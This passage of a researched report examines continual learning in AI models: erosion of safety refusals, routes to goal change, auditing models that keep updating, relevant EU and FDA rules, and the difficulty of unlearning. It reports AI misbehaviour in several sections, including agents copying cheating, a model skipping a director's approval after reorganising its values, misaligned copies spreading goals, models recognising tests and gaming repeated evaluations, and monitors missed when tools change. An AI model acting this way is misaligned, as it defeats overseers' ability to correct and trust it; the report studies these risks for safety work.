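L_user is the loss on the new task, x is a stored request, z is the list of stored scores and f_θ(x) is the list of current scores. Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 5 and "Sure" a score of 1, which makes "Sorry" 98% likely if these are the only two options. If maths training moves both scores to 3, each becomes 50% likely. The squared difference is 4 + 4 = 8, and the penalty pushes the scores back towards 5 and 1.

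After ordinary training on school mathematics, LLaMA2-7B had an attack success rate of 66.0%. With DER, which needed only 250 stored requests, the rate was 0.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. EWC, which protects important weights without storing examples, reduced the attack success rate only to 44.8%. In a harder version of the test, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

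These are excellent results for one round of training on a small, old model. They don't show that the same 250 examples would protect a model through hundreds of updates.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that needs no safety examples. It calculates the size of each training example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the weights. If the right answer is "B" and the model gives that token a probability of 1%, the gradient for the token's score has a size of 0.99, compared with 0.30 at a probability of 70%. Large gradients often came from questions with very short answers, because the models had learned to reply at length.

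The method first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. It then trains on the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The researchers trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn, and averaged the attack success rate over the stages.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
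| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The results for random selection suggest that training on fewer examples explains part of the benefit, but the choice of examples clearly matters too. Average performance on the new tasks was about the same or better. The method needs 51% more computing, and Llama's results varied widely between stages. It may also be poorly suited to learning on the job, because a manager's correction is most useful when the model was confidently wrong, and those cases are the most likely to produce large gradients.

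Users can also corrupt shared learning deliberately. In an early case in 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages on Twitter, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Replay gives some protection against bad data. When 30% of the training examples were harmful, the replay method DER kept the success rate of attacks on LLaMA2-7B at 4.8%.

### From changed behaviour to changed goals

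In all these experiments, agents did something unsafe in a particular test. A change of goals would be more serious, because a goal affects behaviour in many situations, including untested ones. Continual learning might cause such a change in three main ways. There is some evidence for the early steps of each, but none of the experiments above followed a deployed model from ordinary use to a lasting new goal.

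The first route is training in workplaces whose incentives the developer did not choose. A developer can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty before release, but afterwards the tasks come from customers. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people in sales may become more manipulative. A model that learns from success in the same jobs could pick up the same habits, and might then apply them elsewhere.

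In a mild example from the OpenClaw-RL experiment, one of the simulated users rewarded the model for homework answers that did not look AI-written. Bad habits can also spread to other behaviour, as happened with Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. But many real jobs reward honest work.

A more optimistic view is that robust character training, which gives a model stable values and ways of behaving, might survive even a lot of later training. A company could also repeat a little of it before each new version goes live. The existing evidence is mixed. DER preserved refusals very well, while the safety training that Shao and colleagues added afterwards recovered little. Neither study tested character training, and a model can keep refusing dangerous requests while its other values change.

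### Reflection that reorganises values

On the second route, the model changes its values by reasoning about them. Suppose the accounts model has three rules: pay suppliers on time, ask a director to approve large payments and report mistakes. It might, reasonably enough, conclude that all three exist to protect the firm's money. If it then treats protecting the money as its real goal, it might skip the director whenever waiting for approval would incur a late fee. Some researchers use the term "value systematisation" for this process, in which old values become special cases of a simpler, broader one.

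The argument has three premises. Capable agents will question their goals, because planning a long task involves deciding which smaller goals are worth pursuing. Some of this questioning will reach their most basic goals. An agent that learns continually will keep the conclusions it reaches.

The third premise is the strongest, because the purpose of a memory is to save conclusions. The second is the most doubtful, because an agent can ask whether a step is useful without asking whether its whole task is worthwhile, and developers can train it to leave that decision to people. Reorganising values isn't always bad. People did it when they extended their moral concern to animals, for example. But a developer can't easily predict which conclusions a model will reach.

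### Spread between copies

The third route is spread from one copy of a model to others. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this might happen. A model starts with mostly good motives, but one copy adopts a harmful long-term goal during an unusually ambitious task. That copy has a reason to pass the goal on, because more copies working on it would make success more likely. It could do so through shared code, memory files or, in future, shared weight updates. Tests before release could miss the initial change in goals because it may be rare and occur only in real use.

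The essay's main example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period in 2025 called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research treats this as an odd trait that spread during deployment. The episode is evidence that a way of talking can spread through public posts, but not that a long-term goal can. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied their teammates' cheating, are closer to the workplace case, but an agent can copy a trick that earns approval without adopting a new goal.

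Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* claims more broadly that long-term memory could turn a model that is aligned, or only occasionally deceptive, into one that schemes consistently. A commenter objected that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, and that if training did not produce a desire for power, later use is very unlikely to. The commenter accepted that this argument is weaker if a company works hard to prevent scheming in training but does nothing about it afterwards.

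Redwood Research considered the danger "still quite unlikely" for models of the same generation as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), because they were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. Its essay predicts that the risk will grow as models improve. According to the essay, Anthropic's risk report for Mythos was the only company report to discuss this kind of spread, and it gave similar reasons for thinking the risk was low.

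Direct measurements may come soon. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes work with researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute on a test of how misbehaviour spreads through several channels. It also mentions a recent incident in which agents in separate runs shared information through public websites. The incident confirms that copies can pass information to each other, but these agents shared ways of doing a task rather than new values.

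### Could continual learning also make models safer?

Memories in plain language would let a person or another model read what an agent has learned and delete a worrying entry. What an agent chooses to save might also be a clue to its priorities. An agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest.

Some evidence suggests that readable text can help monitors catch harmful outputs. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When agents had changed their tools, it caught only 55% of harmful outputs, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was inside the tool.

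A reviewer who read memories one at a time would also have missed the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because there would be no reason to delete advice to find an object before using it. Text has another disadvantage on the third route, because an agent can copy a file of lessons far more easily than it can steal a model's weights.

Continual learning could also let a developer correct unforeseen misbehaviour within hours, by training the model on that case, instead of waiting for the next major release. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests this is technically possible. But a method that teaches new skills well may not teach good values equally well, and a quick fix for an unnecessary refusal could also make the model less likely to refuse when it should.

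## How can a model that keeps changing be audited?

An audit of an AI model is a set of tests and inspections meant to establish what it can do and whether it is safe to use. Nearly all current audits examine one fixed version. If a model keeps learning, even harmless use can erode its safe behaviour, so a good audit result may not hold for the version people are using a month later.

### Why test results expire

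Usually, a testing institute tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then releases the same model. The report stays accurate until the next version. Similarly, developers freeze aircraft software after certification, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object, often correctly, that requests it refused were for legitimate work, so it learns to refuse less. The original findings on both its abilities and its refusals are now out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

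*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test of a frozen model applies to every user at any time, and that continual learning removes both guarantees. Each update to a shared model creates another version to test, and giving a million users their own adapters or notes creates a million different systems at once.

Suppose a full audit takes two weeks and the developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor did. The developer will release 67 new versions in those 336 hours, so people will be using version 68 by the time the auditor reports on version 1.

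### Thirty thousand trials for one version

Rare failures take a long time to rule out. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% confident that an agent leaks customer data in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no leaks in n tasks would be

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a model leaks in 1 of every 10,000 trials on average, the probability of seeing no leak in n independent trials is 0.9999^n. This falls to 5% when n is ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000. An auditor therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a leak to conclude with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one leak occurs, the same conclusion takes about 47,000 trials.

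Testing all 67 versions this thoroughly would take 2 million trials in two weeks, or about 100 a minute. If each trial takes an agent ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent would have to run day and night. A large company could probably afford this for one shared model. A company with a million personal models would need 30 billion trials for each round of updates. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) also considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually.

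### Why testers can't easily recreate months of memory

Even testing every version of a model would not cover what each copy has stored in memory. Redwood Research's essay on memetic spread argues that testers may be able to write a memory bank as large as a real one, but will find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form during real use.

Suppose a manager tells the accounts model in March to stop querying small differences on one supplier's invoices. In April the model lets a small duplicate charge through, nobody complains, and it makes a note that the office values speed. In June it follows that note when it handles a £9,000 invoice. A tester could write the same notes in a few minutes but would have no reason to choose them, because each one depended on how the office reacted to the one before.

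*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that testers vary the order of users' disclosures, how often users repeat themselves, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Ten disclosures can come in about 3.6 million orders, so testers can try only a tiny sample. Simulated users help testers find risky patterns in the system's behaviour, but a simulated user who seems to become dependent on a chatbot is not evidence that real people would.

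A developer could instead copy the memories of consenting users into a sealed test environment. These memories would be realistic, but the developer could test them only after they had formed.

### Short tests before each release

Cursor runs regression tests on each checkpoint before release to check that it can still do what earlier versions could. These tests are good at catching sudden, large failures. However, 500 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, which is 60 times the limit in the example above.

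Short tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each release lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. With 500 test requests, the scores of two equally safe versions typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance, so the test couldn't reliably detect the drop from one release to the next. After 67 releases, the refusal rate would be 88.3%. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor could easily miss this decline, but would notice it by comparing each version with the last fully audited one.

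Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test fails sound versions 5% of the time, it will block three or four of the 67 releases even if all of them are sound.

Chan warns that a model may overfit to tests that are repeated often, learning to pass them without becoming safer. This could happen even if the developer never trains on the tests, because releasing only the versions that pass selects for passing. A model might also learn to recognise test-like requests and respond more cautiously to them than to ordinary ones. Changing the questions regularly and keeping test conversations out of the training data should reduce these problems.

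The right answers can also change, which makes testing harder. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The accounts model should send an invoice to the same person for approval if only the supplier's name changes, whatever the current signing limit is. But a model that is wrong in the same way in every case would also pass. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied this method to continual learning and thinks it would probably not be enough.

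### A full audit when the model has drifted too far

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measured distance of the version that auditors tested. Drifting too far would trigger another audit.

Choosing a good measure of distance is difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance the weights have moved is a poor guide, and an average KL divergence can be small even when a change is dangerous. Suppose one new version differs from the old one only in style. In every answer, it uses one of two phrasings 55% of the time instead of 50%, which gives an average divergence of 0.005. Another version is identical to the old one except on one prompt in 10,000, where its chance of refusing a dangerous request falls from 99% to 1%. The divergence on that prompt is 4.5, but the average over all prompts is only 0.00045,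 so the harmless change looks 11 times as large as the dangerous one.

A developer can measure drift separately on a set of dangerous requests, which would catch this case if the set includes that kind of request. This test would still miss dangers that nobody thought to include.

The developer also has to decide which version people use during the audit. If the model keeps learning, the new audit will be out of date by the time it ends. Freezing the model for two weeks solves this but gives up much of the benefit of fast updates. A compromise is to give most people the last audited version and let a small group try newer ones. That group would provide fresh on-policy data, though less of it, and would be using models that nobody had fully audited.

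### Testing the procedure that makes the updates

An auditor can also test the update procedure itself by making many copies of the model, letting each learn from a different stream of simulated work, and then testing the results. Each copy's whole learning history counts as one trial. If 59 histories all end safely, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above 5%. If a million users had personal adapters, a 5% failure rate would mean 50,000 unsafe adapters.

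Approving updates one at a time is not enough, because changes that look harmless alone can be harmful together, as seems to have happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If an agent can add any of 20 tools or skills, there are 190 pairs to test and more than a million possible combinations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists the safety of combined updates as an open problem.

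The paper also discusses judge models that change along with the system they grade. Suppose an agent's safety score rises from 90% to 95% after both the agent and its judge are updated. The agent may be safer, or the judge may be more lenient. Grading the same saved answers with both the old and new judges would help distinguish these explanations, though both judges could miss the same problems.

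*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* suggests looking for habits that an agent has picked up from experience by comparing agents whose memories are frozen with agents whose memories update, as SEABench did, and by varying how closely the agents think they are being watched. It also recommends continuing to test after a correction, because the problem may return.

### Forecasting where a model is heading

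Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test every version of every personal system. They propose studying the path a system's behaviour takes as it learns, which they call its trajectory. Their method has four steps:

1. Before release, evaluators run many copies of the system through long series of sessions. Some sessions follow a script, some use simulated users who react to the system, and in others the system chooses what to do next.
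2. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test the system's abilities and tendencies, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests.
3. They use these records to train a predictive monitor, which forecasts later test results from the system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive.
4. After release, the monitor warns the developer if a copy seems to be heading towards unsafe behaviour, if its future is becoming hard to predict or if its inputs look like an attack.

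*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) argues for a similar approach for robots, which can partly choose the experiences they learn from. Its proposed tests also include changes to the robot's body.

Some early evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can be forecast. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained models to read one example of another model's reasoning and predict properties of its behaviour, such as whether it would be consistent when run again. The trained models did better than strong readers without that training. But this task is much easier than forecasting how a model will behave after months of further learning.

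Small differences may also grow too quickly to allow long forecasts, as they do in weather. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour and each update increases the gap by 10%. After 67 updates, the gap is about 0.6. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would delay this by only 24 updates, or five days on a five-hour cycle. If each update instead shrank the gap by 10%, it would almost vanish. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend looking for update rules that shrink such gaps, which they call contractive.

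A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, or attractors, and tests may reach only some of them. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied could easily have passed a 50-round test shortly before its safety collapsed. Even many good trajectories can't rule out a dangerous pattern, though a single bad one proves that such a pattern exists.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest capping how much experience a system can accumulate, so that learning stops before forecasts become unreliable. They also suggest a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. They do not test this programme on a deployed system. Their most practical recommendation is to start with today's agents, whose notes already change their behaviour.

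### Update records and readable notes

When an audit finds a problem, investigators need to know which update caused it. A useful log would list each version's parent, training data, rewards and test results, and the developer would also keep each version's checkpoint. Storing 67 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 1.1 TB.

Suppose version 1 is safe, version 68 is not, and the problem persisted once it appeared. Investigators can test a version halfway between them, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. They need at most seven rounds to find the first bad version. They can then look up the data behind that update in the log.

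However, investigators may not be able to find the cause from the log. An update can combine thousands of users' reactions, and the harm may depend on how the update interacts with earlier training. Training logs may also contain private conversations. Even when investigators find the responsible data, deleting it does not remove its effect from the weights.

Text memory is easier to audit because a reviewer can read what changed since the last audit, delete a suspicious note and run the agent again without it. But harmful notes can look sensible when read one at a time, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so auditors also have to test how an agent behaves with all its notes in place.

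### Reading a model's internal activity

Auditors could also look inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch a problem before the model's behaviour visibly changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected, but acknowledges that current methods describe fixed models and that no mature method exists for tracking these features as a model learns.

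Some tools already help audit fixed models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Such awareness can make ordinary tests misleading. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. If the model's weights changed, they would need to check that the descriptions were still informative.

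Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, says that Anthropic does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. However, the company already runs monitors based on them on models in use. Lindsey says the need for them is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

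### What the EU AI Act requires when a system changes

The EU AI Act's main rules for systems that keep learning after release cover high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or price health insurance. A provider must show in a conformity assessment that such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a recruitment system gives low rankings to graduates of one university. The employer hires few of them, and the system learns from the hiring records that such applicants are poor candidates.

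A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The definition is not limited to changes in weights, so a change in saved notes could qualify too.

Article 43 exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the technical documentation describes them. A recruitment company might specify that weekly updates can change how much weight the system gives to work experience, provided that error rates for men and women stay within two percentage points of each other. Updates within those limits would be exempt, but an update that widened the gap to five points would not.

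Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. On that timetable, the provisions on feedback loops, reassessment and predetermined changes do not yet apply in December 2026.

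Providers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations under the Act since 2 August 2025. A model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then evaluate it and reduce serious risks. These rules do not include the exemption for predetermined changes.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

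- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against set criteria and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect

Suppose a device finds possible tumours on lung scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the new version finds at least 92% of tumours on a sealed test set and does no worse on images from older scanners. If the retrained model finds 90%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover a change that makes the device diagnose heart disease, because that would alter its intended use.

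The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. It comes close to approving an update procedure, but each version still has to pass its tests. This works well for a device that has a narrow job and reliable correct answers to test it against.

### Do rules built around fixed models still fit?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning could undermine rules that treat a model as a finished product. A threshold based on training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones during use. An audit before release may miss dangerous skills that the model later picks up in a university laboratory. Rules on how AI companies develop models may also become less effective, because important changes would happen after the models leave the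 company.

The objection to compute thresholds is strong. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and trains an adapter for one minute a night would take about 55 million nights to reach that threshold. Yet in the experiments on harmless fine-tuning, far less training could weaken a model's refusals.

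The broader argument is less convincing for high-risk systems in the EU and medical devices in the US, which are covered by schemes for planned changes. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers allow models to change, and both schemes already do this. He doesn't discuss either scheme, and he mentions the EU Act only for its use of compute thresholds.

However, both depend on describing the changes beforehand. A manufacturer can list the scanners that a medical device may learn to use, but the developer of a general office assistant can't list everything that a million offices will teach it. The developer could set limits, such as a ban on changing payment approvals, but would have to prove that learning never breaks them. A vague plan to "improve from user feedback" would give a regulator almost nothing to check.

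Wilf-Townsend's other concern is responsibility. He imagines a developer whose model does not discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent whose ordinary use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have no way to detect it. If the system sets health insurance prices, the EU AI Act would treat it as high-risk and generally make the software company its provider. The Act can transfer a provider's duties to anyone who makes a substantial modification, but it is unclear whether an agent "makes" one just by using a product designed to learn.

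Regulators could inspect individual copies to find such changes, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this would raise serious privacy concerns. An inspector might have to read clients' medical details to discover what the insurance agent's copy had learned.

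## Why is it hard to undo what a model has learned?

When an audit finds that a model has learned something harmful, the developer needs a way to undo it. Rollback can mean returning the whole system to an earlier state or removing the effect of particular training data. How hard it is depends on what the developer wants to undo, as five cases from the accounts office show.

| What to undo | Example | How feasible it is |
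|---|---|---|
| A whole checkpoint | Last night's version is worse than the one before | Easy if the old copy exists, but the model loses everything it has learned since |
| One update in a chain | An update two weeks ago taught the model to skip a tax check | Hard, because later updates built on it |
| One person's data | A former customer wants her emails removed | Expensive by retraining, unreliable by cheaper methods |
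| A written memory | A note gives the wrong signing limit | Easy for the note itself, harder for summaries based on it |
| Effects in the world | The model has paid a supplier twice | Impossible by changing the model, so people have to repair the damage |

A checkpoint is a file, so a developer that kept an earlier one can load it again. OpenAI did this after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. That update was the newest, so the rollback didn't discard any later ones.

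### One bad update among twenty

Suppose a model gets a new version every five hours, and update 5 teaches it to skip the tax check on some invoices. Nobody notices until after update 20. Restoring version 4 removes the fault but also loses updates 6 through 20. Repeating those 15 updates at five hours each takes at least 75 hours, or just over three days.

The developer could save time by replaying stored data instead of waiting for new responses from users, but that data came from versions 5 to 19, which all had the fault. If a clerk accepted payments that the model had approved without a tax check, the stored records reward skipping the check, and replaying them could teach version 4 to do the same. Deleting every record that mentions tax would not remove subtler effects, such as users who stopped giving the model difficult invoices. Collecting new data from version 4 avoids the problem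 but takes the full 75 hours.

The developer also can't just subtract update 5's change from the weights, because later updates depended on it. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each update is one gradient step of size 0.25. Update 5 has the loss (w − 4)², which moves w from 0 to 2. Update 6 has the loss (w − 1)², which moves w from 2 to 1.5. Subtracting update 5's change of 2 leaves w at −0.5. But if update 5 had never happened, update 6 would have moved w from 0 to 0.5. The subtraction removes too much because update 6 had already reversed part of update 5.

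Edits to single facts are easier to separate. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reversed chosen edits and largely preserved the others when the number of edits was moderate. Edits spread over several layers were usually harder to reverse than edits to one layer. This suggests that updates from a loop like Cursor's, which adjusts all the model's weights, may be hard to reverse.

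### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove one person's data from the weights is to retrain the model without it, which researchers call exact unlearning. SISA, a method from 2021, reduces the work by splitting the training data into parts called shards and training a separate model on each. The system combines the models' outputs by vote to produce each answer. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this is about 5% of the work of retraining everything. SISA also saves checkpoints during training, so retraining can start from just before that record first appeared.

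The saving shrinks as deletion requests build up. If 20 people with data in random shards ask for deletion at once, about 13 of the 20 models need retraining. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that such methods are generally impractical at modern scale because even partial retraining is too expensive for the largest models.

Learning from live users creates a further problem for SISA. If 20 models answer users together, a record in one shard affects their joint answers. Users' reactions to those answers then go into the other shards, so retraining one model no longer removes every effect of the record.

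### Training a model to forget

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of starting again. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

L is now the loss on the data to be forgotten, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that data. Too many steps can damage the rest of the model, so other methods limit how much the model changes or also train on data worth keeping.

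Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested whether methods that use only the data to be forgotten can match retraining. They trained models on the same four data sets in four different orders, then made each model unlearn the set that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by over 20% depending on the order. Models were usually slowest to unlearn the refusals when they had learned them last, even though the most recent training is the easiest to undo by restoring a checkpoint.

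For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues proved that gradient ascent makes differences caused by training order grow exponentially. If each step multiplies the gap between two models by 1.1, the gap is 117 times as large after 50 steps, so the same procedure can't bring both models close to one retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data or that prepare for deletion during training, as SISA does. Even so, the experiments suggest that an unlearning procedure that works on one personal model may work badly on another, because each model learns from its user in a different order.

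### Removed knowledge can return

Unlearning is especially fragile in a model that keeps training afterwards. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors, then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, and the other covered the full names of different authors. The researchers then checked whether the model could again give the forgotten authors' full names.

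The form of the questions mattered more than their subject. The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none, even though its questions contained the forgotten names. The second set restored names after only a few updates.

An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), found that text on a related subject restored more knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that *BLUR*'s sets of text differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When the number of steps was equal, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about the character.

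Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with one old model, but the finding matters for any system that trains on routine work. If the accounts model unlearns one customer's bank details, training on similar requests about other customers might restore those details.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers an explanation: unlearning often trains some neurons to suppress knowledge that remains in the weights. Later training can weaken this suppression, and so can further unlearning. *CATA* (2026) found that after a model processed later deletion requests, classes it had already unlearned partly returned. *ICU-Bench* (2026) found that over a series of 100 requests, some forgotten information returned and the model also lost knowledge it should have kept.

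Better methods reduce the problem, but they don't guarantee that deleted information will stay deleted through hundreds of updates. Yoon and colleagues largely suppressed relearning by rewording the data in many ways before the model unlearned it. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that withstood later training better than two established methods.

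### Deleting a note and everything based on it

A system with text memory also writes summaries and new notes from old ones, so deleting the original may leave copies. In a test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 such memories. The paper also reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an invented secret, let the system write a summary and then deleted the original record. One direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases, and never from agents that had not been given it. The recovery is unsurprising, because the summaries repeated the original text word for word. In a harder test, only the secret's separate parts and a rule for combining them survived, but three models still reconstructed it in 62–99%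 of cases.

Recovery fell to zero when the system rebuilt every summary that had used the deleted record. Rebuilding them requires a complete list of each summary's sources, which the researchers' artificial setup provided. Users may also have to delete the same information in several places. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps.

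Returning the whole memory to an earlier date avoids the need to trace sources. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete snapshot after every change, and restoring one discards all later memories. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% on questions about the earlier state after a rollback, but only 19.3% when it had the full history and an instruction to ignore later events. Telling a model to disregard something is therefore a poor substitute for removing it. Users can also describe the version they want in plain language, but picking a date from a list would be safer, because on one set of long conversations the system chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time.

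If a system keeps both notes and trained weights, information has to be deleted from both. Otherwise, the next training run could write a surviving note back into the weights. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) therefore proposes a procedure that covers both.

### What a deletion request means for the weights

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. It can apply to a model as well as its training data if the model isn't anonymous, for instance because it can reveal what it memorised about someone. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says regulators may order a company that unlawfully trained a model on personal data to erase the data concerned. Where that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole data set or the model itself, if this is proportionate.

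The French regulator, CNIL, gives more practical guidance. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) says that a company that still has the training data should consider retraining the model unless the burden would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do. The company can handle several requests in one retraining run. It normally has one month to respond, and can extend this by two months for complex cases. After retraining, it must give its users the updated model. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL's final recommendations call for filters on the model's output, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A filter can stop the model from disclosing the data but leaves the weights unchanged.

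Suppose a customer's emails were part of update 5 and a valid deletion request arrives after update 20. To remove the emails by retraining, the company would have to go back to version 4 and repeat updates 5 through 20 without them. A company that updates its model every five hours produces about 430 versions in three months, so waiting to handle several requests together would mean repeating far more updates.

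CNIL also recommends leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first. A loop that trains on conversations within hours leaves people almost no time to object. The EDPB considers it relevant whether people knew that a model would adapt to their data, and whether this would change only their own service or everyone's. A personal adapter makes deletion much simpler, because the company can delete the whole adapter without affecting other users.

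### Faults noticed late and versions people miss

If a fault goes unnoticed for a week, the company may already have deleted the last good checkpoint to save space. By then, the fault may also have led the model to overpay dozens of invoices or email private details to the wrong person. The company can ask suppliers for refunds, but it can't undo the disclosure.

If the firm logged which version took each action, it would at least know which payments to check. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of simulated robots, cautions that such a log shows which version was running when behaviour changed, but doesn't prove that the version caused the change.

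Users may also oppose a rollback. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users within days. GPT-5 was a newer model, but users could react the same way to a rollback that removed a version they liked. They would probably object more strongly if the model had spent a year learning from each of them, because they would lose what it had learned too. Flattery is particularly awkward to correct because the people it affects may prefer the faulty version.

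### Designs that make reversal easier

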